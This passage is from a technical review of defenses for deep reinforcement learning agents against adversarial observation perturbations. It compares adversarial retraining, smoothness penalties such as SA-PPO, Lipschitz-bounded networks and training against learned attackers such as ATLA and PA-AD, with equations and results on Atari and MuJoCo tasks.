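|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 21 | −21 | 10.1 | −21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 | 0 | 25.4 | 0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 |

Retraining lowered the natural return on every task without improving the return under attack on any of them. The PPO agents barely learned to move, and a return of 174 on Hopper means the robot fell almost at once. With attacks on every step, the natural return on Hopper was 6.

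DDPG also gained little. On Hopper, the median agent's return under the strongest attack fell from 606 to 41 when half of the training steps were attacked. On Walker2d, it rose slightly, from 790 to 837. The natural returns published for these agents exactly match those of the ordinary agents on all five tasks, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to determine whether the retraining lowered natural returns.

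These were baselines in a paper that proposed a rival method, and they may have been attacked too heavily during training. Half of all frames were attacked, more than the 40 percent at which Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered, and Mandlekar and colleagues had needed to increase the attacks gradually. Still, the collapse on the robot tasks is too large to blame on slightly poor tuning.

### Robust imitation

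In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fischer, Stalder and colleagues had already avoided much of this damage by splitting the agent into two networks. A Q-network learns in the usual way, and a student network imitates it and plays the game. Zhang and colleagues called this "two-step imitation learning", but the two networks train at the same time.

For each stored frame s, an attack finds a perturbed frame $\hat s$ that makes the student less likely to take its preferred action. The student then learns to choose, on the perturbed frame, the action that the Q-network prefers on the clean one:

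$$L=-\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\big(S(\hat s)\big)_{a^*}\Big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here S(ŝ) is the student's list of action scores. This provides the labels that reinforcement learning lacked. The Q-network never trains on these perturbed frames, so mistakes on them do not directly corrupt its estimates.

In Pong, the student scored 16.7 without an attack and 15.9 under four-step PGD, while an ordinary DQN fell from 20.2 to −20.7. Zhang and colleagues quote higher figures for the student, 19.7 and 18.1, but these come from a version that was also trained under an attack designed to reinforce whatever action the agent already preferred.

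Fischer and colleagues also trained a provably robust version. It uses interval bounds, a simple convex relaxation, to compute limits on the student's scores over all of B(s) at once. If the lowest possible score of one action exceeds the highest possible score of every other, no allowed perturbation can change the student's choice, though that choice may still be a bad one. On average, the student's choices were provably stable for changes of 1.1 to 2.0 gray levels per pixel, depending on the game. The natural return barely changed in Freeway (32.5 compared with 33.0), but in Pong it fell to 5.1 and varied widely from one episode to the next.

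### Why plain retraining failed

Weak training attacks are one possible cause. Behzadan and Munir trained against single-step FGSM, which may not prepare an agent for ten-step PGD. This could explain the score of −21 under attack, but not why the natural return in Pong fell from 21 to 10. Fischer and colleagues also trained the first version of their student against a single-step attack, and it still scored 16.8 in Pong under 50-step PGD. This suggests that a single-step attack can be enough, depending on how the agent learns from it.

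Poor critic gradients may also explain why retraining didn't make PPO robust. Zhang and colleagues retrained PPO under the critic attack, which they describe as flawed for agents without a Q-function. On Walker2d, this attack reduced an ordinary agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet an agent trained under it couldn't walk. A poor critic doesn't explain this collapse. Retraining also did little for DDPG, which does have a Q-function.

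The collapse fits better with the idea that a failing agent collects poor data. A robot that keeps falling over never reaches the states where it could learn to run. This would explain why Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered from occasional attacks but not from near-constant ones, and why Mandlekar and colleagues had to increase the attack frequency slowly.

Further evidence comes from Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*. They found that gradually raising the perturbation budget ε during training worked "extremely poorly" on its own. Their method trains several agents at each budget, starts each from the best agent so far, and keeps the one that does best under attack. It can also skip budgets that this agent already withstands. In Pong, the resulting agents played almost perfectly at budgets up to 25/255. An earlier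 method, RADIAL-DQN, scored −17.7 at 5/255 under 30-step PGD.

A fourth explanation is that plain retraining never directly penalizes the network for being sensitive to perturbations. Kos and Song mapped the actions their agent would choose around a single Pong frame and found that small changes to the input led to many different actions. After retraining, the agent was more resistant to FGSM, but the map looked even more fragmented. This suggests the agent had learned to handle particular perturbations without becoming stable in general, though one frame is weak evidence.

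The successful methods address sensitivity directly. Fischer's student network is trained to match an action chosen on the clean frame. Wu and Vorobeychik adapted a loss from RADIAL that keeps the Q-values of actions the agent did not take close to their values on the clean frame. Both methods therefore give the network an explicit target for its output on a perturbed observation, while plain retraining relies on rewards alone. They also start from better agents or protect the Q-network, so their results cannot separate the effect of better data from that of a direct penalty.

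### Path-finding with four agents

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a more favorable result for PPO. Four agents share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window showing obstacles, other agents and a hint toward its goal, encoded as 75 binary inputs. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps.

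Adv-PPO starts from a competent PPO policy and collects experience without attacks. It then perturbs 30 percent of the observations in each training batch, using gradients from a frozen copy of the original policy. When Ahmed computed the attacks on the policy being trained instead, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. Adv-PPO also includes the SA-PPO penalty and a second penalty for changes under random noise, and it keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack. Ahmed did not test training on attacked observations without these additions, so the result does not show that such training works on its own.

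Ahmed tested the policies under 21 settings of gradient attacks and sensor noise. In the worst setting for each policy, the success rate was 2.5 percent for ordinary PPO and 59.2 percent for Adv-PPO. Without an attack, it was 95.8 percent for ordinary PPO and 96.7 percent for Adv-PPO.

A further term, called MACER, raised worst-case success to 77.5 percent, with 95.0 percent success without an attack. It is based on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an observation and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the policy chooses its top action with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the majority choice cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below:

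$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. MACER penalizes the policy when R is below a target. At Ahmed's settings of σ = 0.10 and a target of 0.20, the policy must choose its top action on about 98 percent of the noisy copies to avoid the penalty, assuming the runner-up gets the rest. The guarantee applies only to the majority choice over noisy copies, but the deployed policy acts on a single observation without added noise.

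The timing of this term mattered. When Ahmed applied it afterward, by training a student to imitate a finished Adv-PPO policy, the success rate without an attack fell to 57.5 percent. Ahmed attributes the drop to the student reaching states for which it had no examples from its teacher. Fischer's student avoids this problem because it plays the game itself while it learns.

Each setting was tested on only 30 episodes, or 120 attempts to reach a goal, so the difference between 95.8 and 96.7 percent is a single attempt. Adv-PPO came from one training run, and the three MACER runs all started from an already trained Adv-PPO policy. The inputs are also unusually easy to protect. At the budgets of 0.20 and 0.30 that Ahmed used for the strongest PGD tests, rounding each input to the nearest whole number would remove the perturbation completely, but Ahmed chose to study training alone.

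The gain also depends heavily on the attack. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 percent to a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20. PGD at the same budget, with ten steps and the worst of five random starts, left ordinary PPO with 72.5 percent success and Adv-PPO with 79.2 percent. At ε = 0.30, the figures were 42.5 and 68.3 percent. Since PGD should normally do at least as much harm as FGSM, PGD probably missed some of the most damaging perturbations. Both attacks are designed to change each agent's preferred action, which may not keep the team from its goals.

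## The view that the policy should be made smooth

With plain retraining, a network must learn from rewards alone that two nearly identical observations call for nearly the same action. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding that requirement to the training loss. For every state s the agent visits, their smoothness regularizer penalizes the largest change in the agent's action distribution that any observation in B(s) can cause. They applied it to three algorithms and called the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

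### The case for smoothness

The argument starts from the claim that the agent's weakness lies in its network rather than in the strategy it has learned. Changing a pixel by one gray level does not move the ball in Pong. If the agent then moves its paddle the wrong way, its network has misread the image, and a better strategy would not fix the error. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues still considered the network the likely main weakness of Atari agents. A similar argument applies to robots, because nearby positions and speeds normally call for similar torques.

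If the right action hardly varies over B(s), a policy that hardly varies there loses little natural return. The bound on the lost return implies that an attacker can also reduce such a policy's return very little.

The method also avoids a likely cause of the collapse seen in plain retraining. The agent collects all its experience without an attack, and perturbed observations are used only to compute the penalty, so they never make a robot fall over during training and spoil the data it learns from.

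### The penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

The bound uses total variation distance to measure changes in the policy, but this distance is hard to compute for most distributions. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance.

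A PPO robot draws its torques from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the covariance Σ is the same in every state. Most terms in the KL divergence between two Gaussians compare their covariances, and these cancel when the covariances are equal. What remains is:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)=\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

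SA-PPO takes the maximum of this expression over B(s) for each of the N states in a batch and adds the average to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{PPO}}+\frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

The weight κ sets how much smoothness counts against reward.

A Gaussian policy with one input and one output illustrates the penalty. Its mean is k·s, with σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.075. The worst observation lies at the edge of B(s) and shifts the mean by kε. At k = 4, the shift is 0.3 and the KL divergence is 0.3²/(2 × 0.3²) = 0.5. At k = 2, the shift is 0.15 and the divergence is 0.125. Halving the slope therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty is largest where the policy is steepest. Doubling σ at k = 4 would also give 0.125, because wider action distributions overlap more for the same shift in the mean.

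The true total variation distances in this example are about 0.38 and 0.20. The slope would have to fall to about 0.1 for the distance to reach 0.01, the level at which the bound becomes informative when γ = 0.99.

DDPG needs a different penalty because its policy is deterministic, so the total variation distance is always either 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If two actions are a small distance d apart, the distance between the two noisy policies is about 0.4d/σ. (The published constant is twice as large because the proof leaves out the factor ½ in the definition.) The constant and σ disappear into the weight κ, so SA-DDPG simply penalizes the largest distance between actions:

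$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$$

A DQN also picks one action, but from a short list, so there is no small change to measure. The penalty instead tries to keep the top action on top. Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation. SA-DQN adds:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Suppose that on the worst perturbed frame, "down" has a Q-value of 4.9 and the preferred action, "up", has 4.7. The penalty is then 0.2, and training raises the value of "up" relative to "down". Once "up" leads every other action by at least the small constant c on every allowed frame, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training. This hinge-shaped penalty protects whatever action the agent currently prefers, even a bad one, so the agent still needs the ordinary DQN loss to learn which actions are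 good.

A strong penalty at the start of training would hold back an agent that hasn't learned anything yet. SA-PPO therefore raises ε from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training. SA-DQN trains without the penalty for the first 1.5 million of its 6 million steps, then raises ε over the next 4 million.

### Finding the worst observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over B(s), which the training program has to estimate for every state in every batch. For PPO, ordinary PGD fails when it starts at the true state. The KL divergence between a policy and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD never moves. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient is $k^2(\hat s-s)/\sigma^2$, which is zero at $\hat s = s$. SA-DQN does not have this problem because a difference between Q-values generally has a nonzero gradient at the true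 state, so ordinary PGD works.

One remedy is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise ξ to each gradient step:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s^{\,k}+\eta\,\nabla_{\hat s}D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big],\qquad \hat s^{\,0}=s$$

Here η is the step size, and a larger β means less noise. The slope is zero at the starting point, so the first step is random. It moves ŝ slightly, to where the slope is no longer zero, and later steps climb from there toward the edge of B(s). Zhang and colleagues found that ten steps were enough for PPO. But the search may stop at a local peak and underestimate the maximum, in which case training penalizes the policy too little.

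Convex relaxation errs in the other direction, because it computes an upper limit on the penalty over all of B(s) without searching for any particular observation. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, so only the nonlinear units between the network's linear layers need to be approximated. A common unit outputs max(0, z), whose graph bends at zero. If z is known to lie between −1 and 3, the relaxation replaces the graph with a region between straight lines that contains it. The upper line runs from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, so at z = 0 it allows an output of 0.75 where the real unit gives 0. With straight lines throughout, the program can carry limits from the input to the output.

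Lowering the upper limit computed by convex relaxation forces the true maximum below it. The limit also makes guarantees about individual actions possible. However, it is loose because the excess at each unit accumulates through the layers, so training may penalize changes that no real perturbation could cause. Interval bounds, the fastest relaxation, take about twice as much computation as running the network, but they are so loose that training becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter, slower relaxation. On one graphics card, an ordinary Atari agent took about 15 hours to train, while SA-DQN took about 40 hours with gradient search and about 50 with convex relaxation.

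### Two attacks that do not need the agent's critic

The critic attack was a poor test for PPO, which learns no Q-function, so Zhang and colleagues built two new attacks. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the action distribution most. It maximizes the same KL divergence that SA-PPO penalizes, and both use Langevin dynamics to do this. The attack is simple and needs no critic, but the largest change in action is not always the most harmful one. It is also a weak test of SA-PPO agents, because their training reduces the same divergence.

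The robust Sarsa (RS) attack aims at the return instead. The agent's policy no longer changes, so the attacker can watch it act and learn a Q-function for it. Sarsa is a standard algorithm for this, named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker trains its own critic to minimize:

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

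The first sum makes the Q-values consistent with the rewards the agent earns, and the second keeps them from changing sharply when an action changes slightly. The attacker's critic needs the same kind of smoothness as the defended policy because, if it wrongly gave harmless actions very low Q-values, the attacker would steer the agent toward those actions. The attacker then searches for the observation ŝ that minimizes $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, and repeats the procedure with several values of λ to find the critic that produces the most damaging attack.

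The second sum had a large effect on the attack on some tasks. Against ordinary PPO on Hopper, adding it lowered the return under attack from 2,757 to 779. On Humanoid, adding it weakened the attack, raising the return from 716 to 1,036. A third attack combined the RS and MAD objectives.

### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary and penalized agents over 50 episodes each. They used five attacks on the PPO and DDPG agents: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS and their combination. They attacked the DQN agents with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Each cell below gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack. "Gradient search" means Langevin dynamics for the robots and PGD for the Atari games.

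| Task | Ordinary agent | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d (DDPG) | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
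| Ant (DDPG) | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Pong (DQN) | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The most striking success was on Humanoid, where the return under the strongest attack rose from 884 to 6,074 and the natural return rose from 5,271 to 6,624. The ordinary agent was a fair baseline, since Zhang and colleagues had retuned it for this task after the usual settings gave only about 2,000. They also trained ordinary PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times each, and SA-PPO's advantage held across runs. The figure of 884 slightly overstates the ordinary agent's robustness, because the RS attack without its smoothing term had reduced its return to 716.

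On Atari, convex relaxation nearly eliminated the effect of the attack, and 50-step PGD did no further damage. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, while the gradient search agent fell from 34,032 to 20,402 under attack. Gradient search did better under attack on most of the robot tasks, perhaps because the larger perturbations allowed there made the relaxation too loose.

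The gains were much smaller on Hopper, where the best SA-PPO agent kept only about 40 percent of its natural return. The results also depended heavily on the attack. The Hopper agent trained with convex relaxation had a return of 3,443 under MAD but only 1,236 under RS, so testing with MAD alone would have made the problem look almost solved. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning later reduced some of these returns further.

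### Smoothness as an aid to learning

The rise in natural return on Humanoid fits the argument of other researchers, who wanted smooth policies for a different reason. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, argued that a large network can represent far too many policies, most of them jagged and useless. The motion of a simulated robot follows smooth physical laws, so a good policy should also be smooth. Penalizing jagged policies narrows the search and should let the agent learn from less data.

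Their penalty for TRPO uses the average of the KL divergence in both directions. For Gaussians with equal covariance, the two directions are equal, so this penalty is the same as SA-PPO's. For DDPG, they tried two versions. One penalizes the squared distance between actions, much as SA-DDPG does. The other penalizes only the critic, for changes in its estimate $Q(s,a)$ when the observation is perturbed. Because the gradient is zero at the true state, they started the search from a random point in $B(s)$.

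Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per method for half a million steps each. With the penalty, TRPO reached a higher average return on Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and its results varied less between runs. In tests on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the smooth policies also lost return more slowly as perturbations grew. These tests are weaker evidence because the attack searched for the largest change in the action, as MAD does.

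### Networks that are smooth by construction

A penalty acts only on the states that the agent happens to visit during training. An alternative is to build a network that cannot change quickly anywhere. A function f has a Lipschitz bound of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2\quad\text{for all }x_1,x_2$$

The policy k·s in the earlier example has a Lipschitz bound of k. For a deep network, computing the exact value is NP-hard, so designers enforce a limit that is easier to calculate. Spectral normalization, the best-known method, divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch any input. Each layer, and therefore the whole network, can then stretch an input by a factor of at most 1. Multiplying the network's output by L sets the limit to L.

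This limit is safe but stricter than necessary, since the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested this on Pong in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. With L = 20, a spectrally normalized PPO policy had a measured sensitivity of only about 6 and lost nearly every point, scoring −18.7. They did much better with "Sandwich" layers, which limit the weights and the nonlinear units together, so an individual set of weights may stretch its input by a factor of more than 1 as long as the layer as a whole does not. A Sandwich policy with L = 10 scored 19.5, compared with 20.1 for an ordinary network, but beating the Sandwich policy took an ℓ∞ perturbation 5.5 times as large and nearly twice as much random noise as beating the ordinary network.

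Barbara and colleagues also trained agents to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. A bound of L = 4 smoothed the switch and barely lowered the return, from −153 to −157. The smoother policy kept the pendulum upright under perturbations that made the ordinary policy fail. The test was demanding because the attacker could follow gradients through the simulator and minimize the return directly. At L = 3, performance got worse, probably because no good policy for this task is that smooth.

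The ℓ2 norm in this definition is a poor match for the usual attack budget. An attacker who may change each of 28,224 pixel values by up to ε can move the input by up to 168ε in the ℓ2 norm, so with L = 10 the output can move by up to 1,680ε. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* instead builds policy networks whose Lipschitz bound uses the ℓ∞ norm, the norm that defines this budget.

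### Whether smoothness is enough

Zhang and colleagues became the penalty's main critics a year after proposing it. Their gridworld agent had failed under attack even though it had no neural network to make smoother. A smoothness penalty also doesn't take rewards into account. It trains the agent to act similarly in states that look similar, but not to choose an action that is safe in all of them or to avoid places where a mistake would have serious consequences.

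They supported the objection by training SA-PPO agents on Hopper with increasing values of κ. Under the strongest attack, none of these earned as high a return as the new agents they had trained against a learned attacker. At the largest value, κ = 1.0, the natural return fell to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary agent. A one-legged robot has to react to its own tilt to stay upright, and a heavy penalty suppresses that reaction along with the sensitivity to perturbations. On HalfCheetah, even the value of κ that worked best under attack cut the natural return from 7,117 to 3,632.

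However, the comparison does not isolate smoothness as the problem, because the new agents that beat SA-PPO on Hopper also had memory. An agent without memory that was trained against the learned attacker earned 976 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,076 for SA-PPO.

The objection probably applies more to robots than to Atari. Any two frames that Pong can produce almost always differ by more than one gray level somewhere, so the agent loses nothing by treating all of B(s) as one frame. A robot's state, however, has many other real states within ε of it, and some of them may need a different torque. This would explain why the penalty nearly solved the problem on Atari but helped only up to a point on Hopper.

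Defenders of the penalty can reply that it has become more useful combined with other methods than on its own. When Zhang and colleagues added it to their agents with memory, the return under the strongest attack rose from 716 to 3,765 on Ant, from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah and from 1,224 to 1,772 on Hopper. It barely changed on Walker2d (3,219 to 3,239).

In 2026, Andam and colleagues found the same pattern with two other methods. RADIAL trains the policy on the worst action probabilities that a perturbation could cause, and WocaR-RL favors actions whose worst-case value is high. The table gives each agent's lowest return under 2,328 learned attackers.

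| Task | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL with penalty | RADIAL | RADIAL with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −89 | 4,397 | 4,028 | 4,614 | 3,796 |
| Hopper | 596 | 1,151 | 859 | 1,054 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 185 | 4,444 | 543 | 3,977 | 401 |

The penalty helped both methods on every task. On Walker2d, all three methods failed on their own, but the combinations did well. The penalty alone scored 401, far below the 2020 figures, perhaps partly because Andam and colleagues first selected agents by natural return, which favors agents with a weak penalty.

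They also offer an explanation. For each method, they proved an upper bound on the lost return that has two terms: the method's own objective and the change in the policy that the smoothness penalty measures. For RADIAL, the first term evaluates the attacked actions in states that the unattacked agent visits. But an attacked agent soon reaches other states, and the second term accounts for this drift, which RADIAL alone does not control. The constants in these bounds are too large to use directly as the penalty's weight.

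Andam and colleagues therefore adjust the weight during training. Their method, RaC-SA, sets a tolerated loss under attack, such as 20 percent of the natural return. It raises the weight while the estimated loss exceeds this level and lowers it otherwise. Compared with a fixed weight, this raised the lowest return under attack from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d. It made no improvement on Hopper (1,074 compared with 1,129). This fits the earlier sweep, as the penalty's weight does not seem to limit the agent on that task.

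## The view that agents should train against a learned attacker

The smoothness penalty does not teach an agent which situations to avoid. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues argued that only an attacker that plans ahead can teach this, so they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too, alternating between training the agent and training the attacker.

### Policies that are unsafe in themselves

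Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the argument with two bridges over a deep valley, one short but narrow and the other longer but wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather. In thick fog, a traveler who slightly misjudges their position can fall from the narrow bridge but would be safe on the wide one. A smoothness penalty may help the traveler walk steadily in the fog, but it gives no reason to take the wide bridge. The gridworld agent that never reached its target had the same kind of weakness.

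Most gradient attacks are poor at exposing such weaknesses because they optimize over only one step. FGSM and MAD change the current action regardless of its consequences. The RS attack uses long-term values, but its critic learns them from the agent acting without an attack, so it rates each action as if the attack would stop one step later. By that measure, pushing a robot slightly off balance now to topple it two steps later is almost pointless, because an agent left alone would recover.

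### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

When the agent is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms can train it. Zhang and colleagues used PPO. Their attack, which later papers call SA-RL, repeats four steps:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, with one number for each coordinate.
2. The program adds Δ to s and clips the result to B(s), which gives the observation $\hat s=\Pi_{B(s)}[s+\Delta]$.
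3. The agent acts on ŝ, and the environment pays the reward r and moves to s′.
4. The attacker stores s, Δ, s′ and its own reward, which is −r.

After each batch of experience, PPO changes the attacker's network to earn more of this reversed reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with RS on ordinary PPO agents and on SA-PPO agents. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Task | PPO, RS attack | PPO, learned attack | SA-PPO, RS attack | SA-PPO, learned attack |
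|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 636 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 | 1,086 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 | −660 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | 268 | −872 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

The RS attack nearly stopped the ordinary Ant agent, while the learned attack made it run backward. The comparison somewhat favors the learned attack because Zhang and colleagues reported the strongest of 100 to 200 learned attackers but only the strongest of 30 RS critics. The extra attempts might explain the small gap on Hopper, but they probably don't explain why the Ant agent ran backward.

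### Alternating training and memory

Zhang and colleagues then used the attack for training, in a method they called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent first collects a batch of experience while a fixed attacker perturbs every observation, and PPO updates the agent. The attacker then collects a new batch against the fixed agent, and PPO updates the attacker. These two steps repeat until training ends.

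RARL, a method from 2017, had already trained agents against a learned opponent. Its opponent disturbs the robot's motion directly, so that the agent learns to cope with changes in mass or friction. An ATLA agent may need memory because, unlike a RARL agent, it does not see the true state.

Zhang and colleagues provided this memory with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM passes a list of numbers from each time step to the next, and training determines what it stores in them. It can therefore base an action on earlier observations and actions as well as the latest observation. The LSTM had 64 units and learned from sequences of up to 100 steps. Their feedforward networks, which have no memory, had two layers of 64 units.

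Results in reinforcement learning vary greatly between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. They ranked the agents using four older attacks and ran the learned attack only on the median agent, so that agent may not be typical under the learned attack. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return over all attacks.

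| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO, feedforward | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
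| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone helped little, because an agent that has never received false observations has had no incentive to learn to discount them. Among agents trained against a learned attacker, however, those with memory did better on all four tasks.

The results on Ant show the limits of training against a learned attacker. The feedforward ATLA agent scored only 33 under attack, and adding memory raised the score to 716. SA-PPO, which uses the smoothness penalty but neither memory nor a learned attacker, scored 2,511, so the penalty may account for much of the combined agent's 3,765.

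To settle this, the table would need to include an agent trained with an LSTM and the penalty but no attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues trained such agents in 2025. Under attack, their agent scored 3,196 on Ant, compared with 2,408 for ATLA with the penalty, but only 281 on Walker2d, compared with 2,359 for ATLA. The learned attacker seems to matter a great deal on some tasks and very little on others.

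### Splitting the attacker's task in two

Ant may have been difficult for ATLA because the attacker had to learn to choose 111 numbers at every step. If the attacker learns slowly, the agent trains against a weak opponent. On Atari, the attacker would have to choose 28,224 pixel changes.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the attacker's task smaller. A false observation can do harm only through the action it causes, so the attacker can first decide which action would be most harmful and then look for a perturbation that causes it. Their attack, PA-AD, has one part for each task. The "director" is a network that learns by reinforcement learning, again with the agent's reward reversed. It outputs a direction in which to push the agent's policy. The "actor" doesn't learn at all. It uses the agent's gradients, typically in a single FGSM step, to find the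 perturbation that pushes the policy that way. For a deterministic policy and a target action â, the actor tries to solve:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(x)-\hat a\|^2$$

On Ant, the director chooses 8 torques instead of 111 coordinates. In an Atari game, it works with a short list of joystick moves instead of thousands of pixels, which makes image inputs manageable. But unlike SA-RL, this attacker needs the agent's weights.

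In theory, splitting the attacker into a director and an actor does not weaken it, since an optimal solution to the director's problem gives an optimal attacker. But a single FGSM step may fail to produce the target action even when some allowed observation would make the agent take it. Sun and colleagues found that a simplified actor still led to the optimal attacker in three small examples, but they note that neither PA-AD nor SA-RL is guaranteed to find it in large environments.

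Later tests suggest that PA-AD is most useful when observations have many coordinates. Nakanishi and colleagues used SA-RL and PA-AD to attack an ATLA agent on Ant. With attackers trained using SAC, the agent scored 5,247 under SA-RL and 3,054 under PA-AD. With PPO, the scores were closer, at 2,726 and 2,408.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks on six kinds of agent in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where observations have 11 to 17 coordinates. SA-RL reduced the agent's return more than PA-AD in 12 of the 18 cases, although they trained more PA-AD attackers per agent (1,296, compared with 600 for SA-RL).

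PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker, which replaces the SA-RL attacker. In 2022, it had the best reported robustness on many of the MuJoCo tasks.

### Cost, instability and overfitting

Liang, Sun and colleagues, who had proposed PA-ATLA, soon criticized it. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) argues that alternating training doubles both the computation and the experience needed, and that the attacker's task can be harder than the agent's, especially on Atari.

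Training against a learned attacker has taken longer in published experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on three tasks, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues used 10 million steps instead of 5 million on those tasks, and 20 million instead of 10 million on Ant. In timing tests on HalfCheetah by Andam and colleagues, ATLA took about 2.1 times as long as PPO, and PA-ATLA took about 3.9 times as long. PA-ATLA spent most of its time collecting experience, probably because its attacker computes a gradient at every step.

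Off-policy algorithms need less data, but they are hard to use for training the attacker. The agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the probability that showing ŝ in state s leads to s′ depends on the agent's policy. Whenever that policy changes, the attacker's stored experience becomes out of date. Nakanishi and colleagues compromised by training the agent with SAC, which is off-policy, and the attacker with PPO, which is on-policy. The agent needed only 0.5 to 3 million steps, but the attacker needed another 5 to 10 million.

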